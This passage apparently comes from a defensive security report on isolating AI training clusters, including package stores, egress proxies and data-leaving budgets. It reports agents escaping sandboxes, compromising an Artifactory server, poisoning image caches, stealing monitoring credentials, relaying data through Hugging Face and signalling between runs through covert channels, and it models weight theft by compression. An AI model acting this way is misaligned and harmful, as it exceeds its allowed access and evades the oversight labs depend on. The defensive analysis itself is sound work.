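The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. Short lifetimes and quick revocation limit the damage from a stolen credential, but not from a stolen signing key like Artifactory's, which lets the thief issue new credentials.

### What independence is worth

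Suppose a lab has two layers, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any one training run. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same run is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that one administrator's credential can rewrite both layers. Let *c* be the chance that agents get hold of it, and *q* the chance that a layer fails for some reason of its own. Then

P(both fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*².

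The joint risk can't fall below *c*, however good the layers are. If *c* is 0.5% and each layer still has a total failure rate of 1%, *q* is also about 0.5%. Both layers then fail together in about one in 200 training runs, fifty times as often as they would if they were independent. Adding a third layer that the same credential can rewrite would lower the joint risk only from 0.5025% to about 0.5000%. Giving one of the original two layers a separate credential would lower it to one in 10,000, provided nothing else connected them.

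Layers can fail together if they run the same vendor's software or start from the same faulty template. Two firewalls with identical allowlists will both permit a connection to a vulnerable package server, so they would have given no more protection than one against the main route used in July 2026. The 1% figure is also misleading if readers take it to describe random breakdowns, because an agent that has found one hole will go on looking for the next.

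An administrator can check whether any two layers are independent by looking for a single credential, machine, file or person that could disable both. By this test, often no more than two of the four layers are independent. The sandbox rule and the cluster policy usually depend on the same host, and the subnet and gateway often share an administrator account. Moving the gateway to its own account probably improves safety more than adding a fifth layer.

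Detection also needs independent layers, since an agent may steal the monitoring tool's credentials, as happened on 19 July. OpenAI now argues that prevention, detection and mitigation each need several overlapping controls, and that labs should expect models to attack those controls.

### A segmented cluster or a separate one

All these measures segment a network that remains connected to the rest of the lab. The alternative is an air gap, where the cluster has its own hardware and no connection to any other network. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that, according to security experts, ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models most capable of hacking, and air-gapped testing may become essential.

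| | Segmented cluster | Physically separate cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Firewalls, extra accounts and much engineering work, but shared hardware | Its own GPUs, storage and staff, which may sit idle between projects |
| Speed | New packages and security fixes can arrive within minutes | Staff must check each update and carry it in |
| Remaining paths outward | Every permitted service, the control plane and private links | Removable drives, maintenance laptops and any link that somebody adds for convenience |
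| Remaining paths between runs | Shared services and shared hosts | The same, inside the cluster |

An air gap suits evaluation much better than training. For an evaluation, the lab can copy the finished weights into the separate cluster once, run the tasks and copy the scores out. Training needs constant traffic between the sandboxes, the model servers and the learner, so all three have to be inside the cluster. If the lab mixes hacking tasks with other kinds, as Xiaomi does, it has to either move the whole training run into the cluster or train on the hacking tasks in a separate stage.

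OpenAI says that complete physical isolation isn't currently feasible for its training because it needs outside services to run and monitor experiments, though its models now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. A lab could avoid some of this dependence by running its own logging and login systems on the isolated network, but it would have to build, patch and staff them. Slow updates would also leave known flaws open for longer, and an agent could exploit those flaws to reach other runs or the grader even if it couldn't reach the internet.

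Segmentation also disrupts research. OpenAI reports that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Immediately after the July incident, it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then had to examine the workloads one at a time.

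As a compromise, a lab could use one-way links, which carry data in a single direction because they lack the hardware for the other. One link could bring packages into an otherwise isolated cluster, and another could carry logs out to the lab's monitoring staff. An agent could still hide information in the logs or try to attack the program that reads them, but it would get no reply, so it couldn't browse the web or hold a session on an outside machine.

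Neither design stops agents that share hardware from signalling to each other. OpenAI had two agents try to exchange test messages from separate virtual machines on one physical host, with no network between them and no file that both could write to. They succeeded by having one agent change which data the processor's cache held while the other measured how quickly it could read that data. 机器之心 reports that agents also communicated through shared storage, competition for processor time and a cache of security certificates.

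Most of these channels were slow and hard to use. In most of the tests, researchers had suggested the channel or supplied the code for the messages, although in one test the agents worked out both from a broad list of weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems it found and now monitors for this kind of communication. To remove the processor channels completely, a lab would have to use separate machines for runs that must not communicate, even inside an air gap.

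For most training, a segmented cluster in its own cloud account, with no outbound route and very few permitted services, seems a better tradeoff than an air gap. The case for an air gap is strongest when a lab evaluates its most capable hacking models with their safeguards removed, because the risk per run is highest and the cluster can be small.

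## Designing the package and image store

Even a cluster with very few permitted services has to supply its sandboxes with software. To attack a program, an agent usually needs a debugger, a compiler, tools for reading compiled code and libraries for sending the target malformed input. Building a browser or kernel target may take dozens more packages. The lab also needs disk images for its sandboxes and target machines. A target's image has to contain the vulnerable version of the software, often with particular settings, or the exercise won't work.

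An ordinary company package server is poorly suited to this work. Companies often configure theirs to block software that has known vulnerabilities or that a malware scanner flags, but a hacking task may need both kinds. Tasks also need old versions, which public registries sometimes withdraw.

### Four ways to supply packages

The safety of a package store depends largely on what it does when a sandbox asks for a package it doesn't have.

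When a sandbox requests a package that a live caching mirror doesn't hold, the mirror downloads it from a public registry, saves a copy for later requests and passes it on. The sandbox's request therefore causes outbound traffic, even though the sandbox has no route to the internet. The outbound request includes the package's name, so an agent could hide a short message in a made-up name. Outside content can come in the same way, because anyone can publish on most public registries. Many mirrors also check for newer versions of packages they already hold, so even a request for a stored package may cause traffic. OpenAI gave Artifactory internet access for this kind of downloading.

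A mirror limited to approved packages checks each requested name against an allowlist and refuses unlisted packages without contacting any outside server. It fetches a listed package that isn't yet in the store, so an agent can still cause some outbound traffic, but only for names on the list. The list has to name individual packages rather than whole registries. A Go package's name usually includes the address of the site that hosts its code, which probably helped the DeepSeek agents that used a Go mirror to download from GitHub. The mirror server still has an internet connection, so a server-side request forgery flaw could let an agent bypass the list.

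A dated read-only snapshot is a copy of a registry, or of selected parts of it, as it stood on a particular day. If a package is missing, the server returns an error instead of contacting a registry, so the lab can remove the server's route to the internet. A snapshot also gives every attempt at a task the same software versions, so an update halfway through training can't change the rewards. If the snapshot predates the fix for the bug in a task, the agent can't find the answer by installing the repaired version.

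The lab can also build each task's dependencies into its image. The host loads the image before the agent starts, so the sandbox needs no package server. An attempt to install anything else fails because there is nothing to connect to. The main cost is the work of rebuilding images whenever a dependency changes. Storage seems manageable. If each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks needed 2 GB of its own software, the images would take about 1.8 TB, and less if hosts stored shared parts only once. (The 2 GB is a guess.)

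| Design | Response to a missing package | Can the request cause outbound traffic? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live caching mirror | Fetches it from a public registry | Yes, for any name the agent chooses | A permanent path to the internet |
| Approved packages only | Refuses it, or fetches it if it is on the list | Yes, for listed packages | Keeping the list; the server's internet connection remains |
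| Dated snapshot | Returns an error | No, if the server has no outbound route | Storage, and software that goes out of date |
| Dependencies in the image | The sandbox has no server to ask | No | Rebuilding and testing many images |

For hacking tasks, the safest choice is to build in everything the task is known to need. A snapshot can serve tasks where choosing and installing tools is part of the exercise. A live mirror is hard to justify for hacking tasks, since its main advantage is that staff don't have to decide in advance what agents will need.

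### An importer and a read-only server

The lab still has to bring in new packages from the internet. It can split this job between two machines in separate network zones. One, the importer, has internet access, but no sandbox can contact it. The other, the server, can receive requests from sandboxes but has no outbound route.

An import would work as follows:

1. Staff add a package to the import list, or a program compiles the list from the tasks' definitions.
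2. The importer downloads the package and everything it depends on, through a gateway that permits only a few registries.
3. The importer checks each file against the publisher's signature or checksum, if there is one. It scans the files for malware and tries the installation in a temporary sandbox without a network.
4. The importer writes a manifest, which lists every file with a fingerprint of its contents, and signs it with a cryptographic key.
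5. A separate process copies the files and the manifest into the server's zone. A loader there checks the signature and the fingerprints before publishing the set as a new snapshot.

The importer should copy the snapshot to the server over a path that carries no data back. An ordinary network connection wouldn't work, because the server sends back acknowledgements and could send other data with them. The lab could use a one-way link in its own data centre. In a cloud, the importer could write the snapshot to a virtual disk. The control plane would then detach the disk and attach it to the server as read-only, so the importer and the server would never exchange packets.

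When a sandbox requests something the store doesn't have, staff should review the name before it reaches the import list. If the importer fetched missing items automatically, it would restore the outbound path with a delay, because an agent could request a made-up name and the importer would later send it to a public registry. Before the staff review, a program could compare the names with a stored copy of the registry's index, which would remove most of the invented ones without any outside request.

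#### Why the two sides share no administration

If an agent takes over the server, finds a password that also works on the importer, and can reach the importer over the network, it can get from a machine with no internet access to one that has it. An attack could also go the other way, with a malicious package compromising the importer and using a shared administrator account to change the server's files without going through the checks.

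The lab should therefore put the two machines in separate cloud accounts, with different administrator logins, deployment systems and, ideally, software. The server needs only the public half of the signing key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The private half should be in a separate signing service, so that the importer can request signatures but can't copy the key.

In August, OpenAI set itself the goal that compromising a single supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. An importer and server that share nothing would meet that goal for packages.

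A signature shows that the importer approved a file, but a malicious public package could still pass the checks and end up in the snapshot. Inside a hacking sandbox the harm would be limited, because the lab already treats everything there as hostile. The harm would be worse in a grader or on a host, so those machines should use only software that the lab has examined more carefully.

### How a store carries information between runs

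A store with no internet access can still connect runs that are supposed to be separate. According to OpenAI, the first file that agents are known to have written to its Artifactory server dates from 20 April 2026, about three weeks before the first message. OpenAI found that agents in training often began by writing a note, either as external memory or to test a service.

The lab can test a store by asking whether anything one run does could change the response another run gets. Uploads and folder names fail this test, and agents at OpenAI used folder names to pass messages after the July rebuild. A cache also fails, because a package that another run has already requested arrives faster than one the server still has to fetch, and some servers let clients list what the cache holds. Download counts or a "recently used" page could carry a signal too. METR points out that Artifactory isn't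 designed to keep different users' activity separate, so exposing one run's activity to another was normal behaviour for the product.

A complete snapshot passes the test much more easily, because the server holds the same files before and after each request. Response times may still differ slightly, since a server keeps recently read files in memory and slows down under load. Keeping a copy of the snapshot on each host would limit these signals to runs on that host.

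#### Removing the ability to write

flyingpenguin's *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole*, a critical blog post, argues that the July rebuild failed because the agents could still write to the server. This is right about the message board. METR reports that agents could create its folders with the minimal permissions for installing packages.

Withdrawing a permission works only if the server checks it correctly for every kind of request. It is safer to remove the write functions by choosing software with no upload feature and mounting its disk as read-only. A gateway in front of the server can also reject every request that isn't a simple read. That gateway wouldn't be enough for a caching mirror, because a read can make the mirror fetch and save a file.

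The server also has to log requests, and the agent chooses the text of each request. The log should go to a collector that no sandbox can read, or agents could use it to leave messages for each other. Staff and monitoring programs should treat the log's contents as text written by an agent.

#### Credentials for each run

If the server requires a login, each run should have its own read-only credential that expires when the run ends. Separate credentials let investigators see which run made a request and block that run without stopping the others, but they don't stop agents from exchanging messages.

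Credential expiry also has to work. On 9 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents obtained year-long anonymous access tokens from the rebuilt server. In August JFrog fixed a flaw that could leave a deleted user's credentials working for a short time.

A server that offers only public packages may not need logins. It can recognise each run by the network identity the host assigned to it, so the agent has no token to steal or share.

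#### Separate servers for separate workloads

Coding, research and hacking runs should not share a package server, partly because a shared server would need every feature that any of them uses. The grader and the hosts should get their software from a server that no agent can contact.

Extra servers help only if network rules restrict each workload to its own server. OpenAI's timeline records agents exchanging messages on a second Artifactory server on 17 June. JFrog now advises customers to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach. Snapshots make separate servers easy to run, because each server holds a copy of the same files and has no accounts or database to maintain.

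### Fixing images by digest

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same digest. A container image's manifest lists the digests of all the image's parts, so the manifest's own digest identifies the whole image.

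Most people request an image by its tag, a readable name such as "latest" or a version number. The store decides which image a tag points to, so users trust it to return the right one. The agents that poisoned Artifactory's image cache exploited this trust. According to OpenAI, the server interpreted a crafted request one way when choosing which image to fetch and another way when choosing the trusted name to save it under.

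When a task definition identifies an image by its digest, it contains a fingerprint of the exact image the lab tested. The host downloads the image, computes the digest itself and compares the two. If they differ, the host refuses to start the image, so a poisoned cache can't give an agent control of the target, though it can still break the task. The host should finish this check before it unpacks anything, because the unpacking software may have exploitable flaws.

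The host has to get the expected digest from somewhere the agent can't change, such as a signed task list that the control plane holds. If the host gets it from the store, an agent that controls the store can tamper with an image and supply a matching digest.

Packages need the same protection. *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two flaws that let attackers poison package metadata, which lists the available versions and where to find them. The metadata often includes the digests too, so an installer that relies on it could accept an altered package as genuine. A lock file avoids this problem by recording the exact version and digest of each package in advance. The lab can create the lock file during the import and put a copy in each task's image.

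### What missing packages cost

A closed store breaks a task whenever it lacks something the task needs. Suppose that each package is available with probability *p* and that a task needs *n* packages. If packages go missing independently, then

P(task breaks) = 1 − *p*ⁿ.

If 20 packages each have an independent 99% chance of being available, the chance that at least one is unavailable is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Needing 20 packages is not unusual, because a package often depends on several others.

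| Availability of each package | 5 packages | 20 packages | 50 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.9% of tasks break | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

To keep breakage below 1% for tasks with 20 packages, the store would need about 99.95% availability per package. This target is easier for the lab to meet than for a public mirror, because only the lab can read the tasks' requirements before choosing what to store.

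A missing package breaks every attempt at a task. If each of the 1,568 tasks in one of Xiaomi's training steps needed 20 packages, and each package had a 99% chance of being available, about 285 tasks would break, wasting some 4,600 runs.

In practice, packages don't go missing independently. A store is likely to have the popular ones and lack the obscure ones, so the breakage would be concentrated in fewer tasks. The overall breakage rate might then be lower than 18%, but training could lose most of its tasks in an unusual area such as firmware, and a lab that tracked only that rate might not notice.

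The lab can catch many of these failures before training by running each task's known solution once in a sandbox with the final network rules and adding whatever is missing. If a task has no known solution, the lab can at least install the listed packages and build the target. This testing also matters for safety, since agents at OpenAI probed their surroundings most when an expected tool was missing or broken.

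The test can't identify every tool an agent might reasonably want. A snapshot with a broad selection of debugging and analysis tools would include more of the tools the test misses than a minimal image would, but it would require keeping a server that agents can contact.

### JFrog's fixes after July 2026

JFrog released its first fixes for the incident in late July. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for version 7.161.15 credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. JFrog's security advisories list 43 Artifactory flaws published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with one earlier in the year, none in 2025 and eight in 2024. JFrog rated one of the 43 critical and 17 high.

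This increase probably reflects a more thorough search rather than the software suddenly getting worse. OpenAI's agents had just shown that there were flaws to find, and AI models make searching easier. Competing products may have just as many flaws that nobody has reported.

Six of the flaws could make Artifactory send requests it shouldn't. Five of these were in code for specific kinds of source, such as packages for the Rust language or the configuration tool Terraform. Blocking or repairing one of these paths leaves the others open. Three more flaws affected what the cache stored. The one behind the poisoned image appeared on the list on 12 August, more than two weeks after JFrog's first set of fixes.

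JFrog gave the image flaw a medium rating, perhaps partly because an attacker had to be logged in. Ratings like this can mislead an AI lab. At most companies, logins belong to employees, but in a training cluster they may also belong to thousands of hacking agents.

A lab following the newest version of Artifactory would have needed four upgrades in 32 days to get all the fixes. Few customers move that fast. Smith (2026), in *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches*, gives figures from Wiz for three flaws that attackers were exploiting:

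| Flaw | Time since the fix | Servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| A user with few rights could gain more | Six weeks | 59% |
| The server could give an anonymous user's token to a stranger | One month | 62% |
| A stranger could become an administrator | Two weeks | 49% |

Attackers combined the first two flaws to gain full control. They then installed hidden programs for later access and plugins that ran their own code, as the agents at OpenAI had done in June.

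The token flaw also undermined some of the July advice. According to ToolsLib (2026), JFrog had warned that several of the July flaws could combine into a critical attack if customers allowed anonymous access, which is off by default. In August, JFrog disclosed that some older versions could issue an anonymous user's token even with that setting off.

The flaw that let strangers become administrators could be exploited in Artifactory's default configuration. JFrog disclosed it on 28 August, and attacks began three days later. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September and the other two on 11 September, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

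One victim was OpenInfra Europe, which supports open-source software for running clouds. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* that attackers got into the organization's server on 31 August. Staff found out on 15 September, after the server refused access to a legitimate user. OpenInfra Europe told everyone who had downloaded packages between 28 August and 15 September to stop using them. Users with digests recorded before the attack could have checked which of those files had changed.

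### A repository manager or a plain file server

Artifactory is a repository manager, which stores artifacts, controls access to them, and works with a company's other development tools. A plain file server only sends files already on its disk, so it has a much smaller attack surface (the code and functions an attacker can try to exploit).

| Function | Full repository manager | Plain file server with a read-only disk |
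|---|---|---|
| Fetching from other servers | Built in; six of the 43 flaws involved unintended requests | None |
| Logins and permissions | Accounts, roles and tokens; about two-thirds of the 43 flaws | Few or none |
| Package formats | Interprets many formats, each with its own code | Sends files without opening them |
| Writing | Uploads, folders and caches | None |
| Extensions | Plugins that can run code on the server | Optional modules that the lab can leave out |

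A repository manager also contains a lot of third-party code. JFrog's *Artifactory Fixed Security Vulnerabilities* lists at least five third-party libraries that the company updated or removed for security reasons in an older release, 7.21.3, one of them because of a critical flaw.

Some versions of package store software expect an internet connection. JFrog's *Artifactory 7.117.5 Self-Hosted* (2025) warns that this release tries to download resources from a public address at startup and during normal operation, and advises customers who block that address not to upgrade. In a closed zone, these download attempts would also set off alarms meant to catch an intruder.

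A plain file server can't replace every feature of a full repository manager. Ubuntu and Python packages work well as ordinary files if the importer prepares the indexes in advance. Other formats require specific server responses and may need a small extra program to provide them. The lab can keep a repository manager on the importer's side, where staff can use its search and scanning tools and no agent can contact it. It would still need prompt updates, because a malicious package could exploit a flaw in it during an import.

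Plain file servers also have flaws, for example in how they read requests or handle encryption. An agent that took one over would find public packages on a read-only disk, with no useful credentials and no route to the internet. It could still alter files as the server sent them to other sandboxes, so installers and hosts have to check digests even when the server is simple.

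## Designing the proxy for web access

Some tasks require material that a package store can't supply, such as documentation for an unfamiliar file format, the public record of a vulnerability, or a live web page. A lab can provide these through a forward proxy while giving the sandbox no direct route to the internet. The proxy, like Artifactory at OpenAI, is then a machine that agents can contact and that can contact the internet.

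The payments company Stripe built and publishes a proxy, *Smokescreen*, for a similar problem. Stripe's servers send notices to web addresses that outsiders supply, and an outsider could supply one that leads to the company's internal network, an attack called server-side request forgery. Smokescreen sits between those servers and the internet and refuses such requests. Bullen (2026), who leads AI security at Stripe, reports in *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* that the company now contains its AI agents partly by controlling their egress. Bullen argues that no defence reliably stops prompt injection, in which text on a page or in a file gives an agent instructions its operator never intended.

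### The path of a request

Suppose an agent asks for a page of Python's documentation. A well-designed proxy would handle the request in nine steps.

| Step | What the proxy does | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the run | Matches the connection to one run | Staff can't limit, block or investigate a single run |
| 2. Check the name | Compares the site's name with that run's allowlist | The agent can contact any public site |
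| 3. Look up the address | Asks for the site's address, once | If the sandbox does the lookup instead, it needs a DNS route of its own |
| 4. Check the address | Refuses internal addresses, the metadata service and the lab's public servers | A permitted name that points inward opens the lab's network |
| 5. Check method and size | Permits short requests that only read | The agent can upload files, post messages or log in |
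| 6. Fetch | Writes a fresh request and sends it to the address it checked | Data hidden in the agent's original request goes out with it |
| 7. Recheck redirects | Starts again at step 2 for each new address | A permitted site can send the proxy anywhere |
| 8. Record | Logs the run, the address, the size and the decision | Investigators can't trace an attack to a run |
| 9. Return | Passes back the page, up to a size limit | One run can fill its disk or use up the shared connection |

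Smokescreen identifies each client by a certificate, a cryptographic credential that the client presents when it connects. This suits a company's own servers better than a sandbox, where the agent could read the certificate and share it with other runs. It would be safer for the host to attach the identity. Anthropic describes a design in which a microVM has no external network interface, only a local channel to a proxy on the host. The host can match each channel to a run. Since an agent that escapes its microVM might take over the host, the proxy there should only label requests and pass them to a central proxy, which allows or blocks them.

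A proxy that looked up every name before checking its allowlist would send even forbidden names to outside DNS servers, which would reopen name lookups as a way to send data out of the network.

The name check should use an allowlist rather than a blocklist, because an allowlist refuses any name the proxy fails to recognise, while a blocklist lets it through. In 2022, researchers found two flaws in Smokescreen that let unusual spellings of a blocked name bypass its optional blocklist (described in OSV's *CVE-2022-29188* and by GCVE). Stripe, which develops Smokescreen, recommends allowlists where possible because a blocked site may still be reachable by its numerical address.

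Smokescreen has three policies for applying its allowlist. "Enforce" blocks unlisted sites, "report" permits them but logs a warning, and "open" permits everything. "Report" is useful for finding out which sites a set of tasks needs, but if a lab forgets to switch it off afterwards, the proxy will keep logging requests to unlisted sites without blocking them. Administrators can disable individual policies for the whole proxy, so a lab could rule out "open".

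#### Names that point inward

A domain's owner can point its name at any address, including an internal one. The documentation for Envoy, another widely used open-source proxy, warns in *Dynamic forward proxy* that an untrusted site may point its name at the proxy's own machine, the private network or the metadata service. To prevent this, Smokescreen looks up each name and refuses any address that isn't public.

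The proxy also has to connect to the same address it checked. If it looks the name up a second time, the domain's owner can give a public address for the check and an internal one for the connection, a trick known as DNS rebinding. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, describes a check that blocks names leading to private addresses but calls it best-effort. According to the guide, complete protection would require fixing the address for the whole connection. If customers expect hostile DNS servers, OpenAI advises them to add controls at a lower layer as well.

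Some of a lab's servers have public addresses, which a test for private addresses won't catch, so the lab has to list them separately. It should also make sure that no outside company trusts the proxy's address, because a company that did would admit the agents' traffic too. Stripe, by contrast, sends its traffic through Smokescreen partly to give financial partners a stable address to expect.

#### Redirects

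A redirect is a reply that tells the client to go to a different address. If the program in the sandbox follows the redirect, it sends the proxy a new request, which goes through all the checks again. If the proxy follows the redirect itself, it must be programmed to repeat them. Many ordinary sites have links that forward visitors to any address written in the link, so a proxy that checked only the first address would let agents reach almost any address.

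### Hostname filtering and inspection

Most web traffic is encrypted between the client and the site. To open an encrypted connection through an ordinary forward proxy, the client names the site and asks the proxy for a tunnel. The proxy can refuse, but if it accepts, it only passes along data that it can't read. Smokescreen works this way, so it can apply the checks on the name and address, but it can't see which page the client requests or whether the client is reading or uploading.

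A client can also disguise which site it is contacting. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same addresses, so a program can open a tunnel to a permitted site and then request a different one inside it. This is called domain fronting, and checking the address doesn't prevent it when both sites share that address. Docker describes the problem as inherent to proxying encrypted traffic without inspecting it.

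The alternative is a proxy that decrypts traffic. It presents the client with its own certificate for the site, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The client accepts this certificate only if the lab has configured the sandbox to trust certificates from the proxy.

| | Filtering by hostname | Decrypting and inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| What the proxy sees | The site's name, the address, the amount of data and the timing | Also the page, the method, the headers and the contents |
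| What it can enforce | Which sites a run may contact, and how much it may send | Also which pages it may open and what it may do there |
| What it breaks | Little | Programs that accept only certificates they already know; some traffic other than web pages |
| New risk | None from decryption, but domain fronting remains | A signing key that can impersonate any site, and much more code for an agent to attack |

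A proxy can limit the HTTP methods used in encrypted traffic only if it decrypts that traffic. The open-source *zerobox-network-proxy* has a limited mode that permits only methods meant for reading. In that mode, it refuses encrypted tunnels it can't decrypt, because it couldn't distinguish a read from an upload inside them. Refusing them is the right choice, since almost all web traffic is encrypted and would otherwise escape the limit.

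The signing key is the most serious new risk because anyone who steals it can pose as any website to every machine that trusts the proxy. The lab should therefore create a certificate authority (the source of trusted certificates) for the sandboxes alone, and never install it on hosts, staff laptops or servers. The key can stay in a separate signing service, like the one that signs package manifests. The proxy must also verify the real site's certificate, since the sandbox no longer can.

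Decryption is easier to justify in a sandbox than in an office, where people object that it exposes employees' banking and medical details. But an agent can encrypt a message before putting it in a request, and the message will still be unreadable after the proxy decrypts the request. Inspection therefore gives the lab good control over where and how an agent sends data, but much weaker control over what information the data carries.

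Some programs ignore the sandbox's proxy settings. Anthropic notes that the web-request function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, does this by default. If the proxy is the sandbox's only route out, these programs fail. The lab should fix these failures during task testing or automatically redirect the traffic to the proxy.

### Permitted sites that relay, store or run things

An allowlist is only as safe as the least restricted site on it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made list of about 70 domains for Codex tasks that download software. The list includes google.com and github.com, where anyone with an account can host files. Anthropic and Docker both identify github.com as a domain an agent might use to send data out. Lists like this are reasonable for customers who want help with ordinary code but would be a poor starting point for a cyber-capable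 agent.

Three kinds of allowed site let an agent get around the allowlist. Sites that accept uploads let it leave data for someone else to collect. Sites that run users' code give it a computer outside the lab. Sites that fetch other pages on request, such as translation and archiving services, are in effect proxies with no allowlist.

Hugging Face does all three. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents that misused the company's web cache on 26 May went from their first uploaded file to a working relay on Hugging Face in 50 minutes. The web cache was allowed to reach the site, and nobody had limited what it could do there.

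#### Permission for actions

Codex customers can restrict an agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web methods meant for reading. A rule like this would probably have stopped the agents on 26 May, because creating a repository and uploading a file both require other methods. It also blocks some legitimate downloads, because Git, the usual tool for copying source code, normally downloads using POST, a method meant for sending data. The lab can avoid the problem by supplying source code from its package store.

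The proxy needs a separate rule for credentials. On 13 May, an agent with internet access through the web cache used someone's exposed Hugging Face token while looking for a missing file. Restricting HTTP methods might not have stopped it, because it was trying to read. A decrypting proxy can remove any login details from a request before sending it, so that the agent sees only what an anonymous visitor would. URLs can also contain tokens, so the proxy has to restrict those too.

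Even an anonymous read request can make a site run code and contact other sites. In July, agents at OpenAI had a public screenshot service open pages that contained small programs. The service's browser ran the programs, which sent requests to other sites, and the agents recovered the replies from the screenshots. This traffic went out through Artifactory, but a web proxy that permitted the screenshot service would have had the same weakness, even if it restricted HTTP methods.

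Each permission has to specify the site, the part of the site and the action. For a database of vulnerabilities, the proxy might allow only GET requests for record pages, with no login and no text after the record's number in the URL. Before adding a site, staff should ask whether a stranger's request can make the site store, run or fetch anything. If it can, they should permit only the pages that the task needs, or copy those pages into the lab.

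### Live pages or a stored copy

A stored copy of the web works like a package snapshot. It serves pages the lab downloaded earlier and returns an error for any others. OpenAI's web cache was evidently closer to a live mirror, since it forwarded requests to outside sites.

| | Live fetching | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside requests | At least one for each new page | None |
| Age of the pages | Current | As old as the last download |
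| Same page for every attempt | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Forms, logins and interactive pages | Work if the rules permit them | Mostly don't work |
| Pages that give away the answer | Hard to block completely | The lab can remove those it finds |
| Main remaining danger | Permitted sites that store, run or relay | Flaws in the search software; signals between runs |

Much of the material that hacking tasks need is easy to store. Manuals change slowly, and the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws, is available as a full download. Ten million pages at 100 kB each (both figures are guesses) would take about 1 TB, which is small for a training cluster. The importer that brings in packages can also bring in pages over the same one-way path.

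The search engine over the stored pages needs more care than the pages themselves, because it interprets whatever the agent types. It should have no outbound route. As with a package store, nothing an agent does in one run should be able to change what an agent sees in another. Suggested searches or a list of popular pages would break this rule.

By default, Codex's web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI gives prompt injection as the reason. An outsider can't change a stored page while an agent is reading it, though the page may already have contained hostile text when OpenAI copied it. But when a customer turns off the Codex sandbox, search also switches to live results by default. In a training cluster, staff should decide whether to allow live pages separately from whether to relax the sandbox, and should do so for each kind of task.

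For hacking tasks, a stored copy seems the better default. A few tasks will need a current page or a working site. For those, the lab can often build an imitation of the site inside the cluster, and fetch live pages only when an imitation isn't enough.

### An egress budget

Checks on names and actions will sometimes fail, so the lab should also limit how much data can leave. Even a cap of 1 MB a day for each run allows 10 GB a day across 10,000 runs. In 100 days that adds up to 1 TB, enough for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

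The real total could be higher. If each run lasts two hours and another takes its place, each sandbox slot handles 12 runs a day. A per-run cap then allows 120 GB a day, and 1 TB could leave in just over eight days. The lab therefore needs a cap on the total to limit the worst case, as well as a cap on each run to stop one faulty or hostile run from using up the shared allowance.

#### How compression changes the sum

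Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long a thief would need to move a model out of a data centre. Their thief has taken over a server that runs the model for customers, and hides pieces of the weights in its replies to accounts that the thief controls. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the model's size, c is its compressed size as a fraction of the original, E is the data each account receives in a day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of that data in which the thief can hide something. For a web proxy, E becomes the cap for each run and N the number of runs. If nobody checks the contents of the requests, s may be close to 1.

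A thief can compress a model so heavily that it is too slow or damaged to use directly, then repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters by a factor of about 16. After retraining on a billion tokens (short pieces of text), it scored only 1.6% lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. At that ratio, the 100 days in the example would shrink to a little over six.

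| Cap on total outgoing data per day | Days to send 1 TB | Days after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 100 | 6.25 |
| 1 GB | 1,000 | 62.5 |
| 500 MB | 2,000 | 125 |
| 100 MB | 10,000 | 625 |

A slower theft gives the lab more time to notice it. If the lab has a 1% chance of detecting the theft on any given day, a thief who needs T days has a 0.99ᵀ chance of finishing undetected, which is about 37% for 100 days and 94% for 6.25 days.

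It is uncertain whether 16-fold compression works on the largest models. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might be compressed 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not test how well the compressed model works. A cautious lab should allow for at least 16-fold compression when it sets a cap.

#### What normal use requires

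The cap also has to be high enough for legitimate work. If a run opens 50 pages a day and each request takes 1 kB, it would send 50 kB, a twentieth of the 1 MB cap. Ten thousand such runs would send 500 MB a day in total. Only outgoing data counts towards the cap, so agents can still read large pages.

The lab can reduce the figure much further by letting agents choose only from a fixed list of pages. A choice among a million pages conveys at most about 20 bits, whereas a free-form request of 1 kB can hold about 8,000. If the proxy writes every request, the same 500,000 requests could carry out only about 1.25 MB a day, plus whatever an agent could signal through their timing. A fixed list is about the strictest version of the enforced formats that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends for all outbound channels, alongside rate limits and quotas.

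Labs have started to limit bandwidth around model weights, but they publish few details. In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights, but didn't give the rate. It expected the limits to become low enough, over time, to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet. It also reported that imposing limits had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems. OpenAI's plan after the July incident includes alerts on unusual volumes, again without a figure. Outsiders therefore can't work out how long a theft would take at either company.

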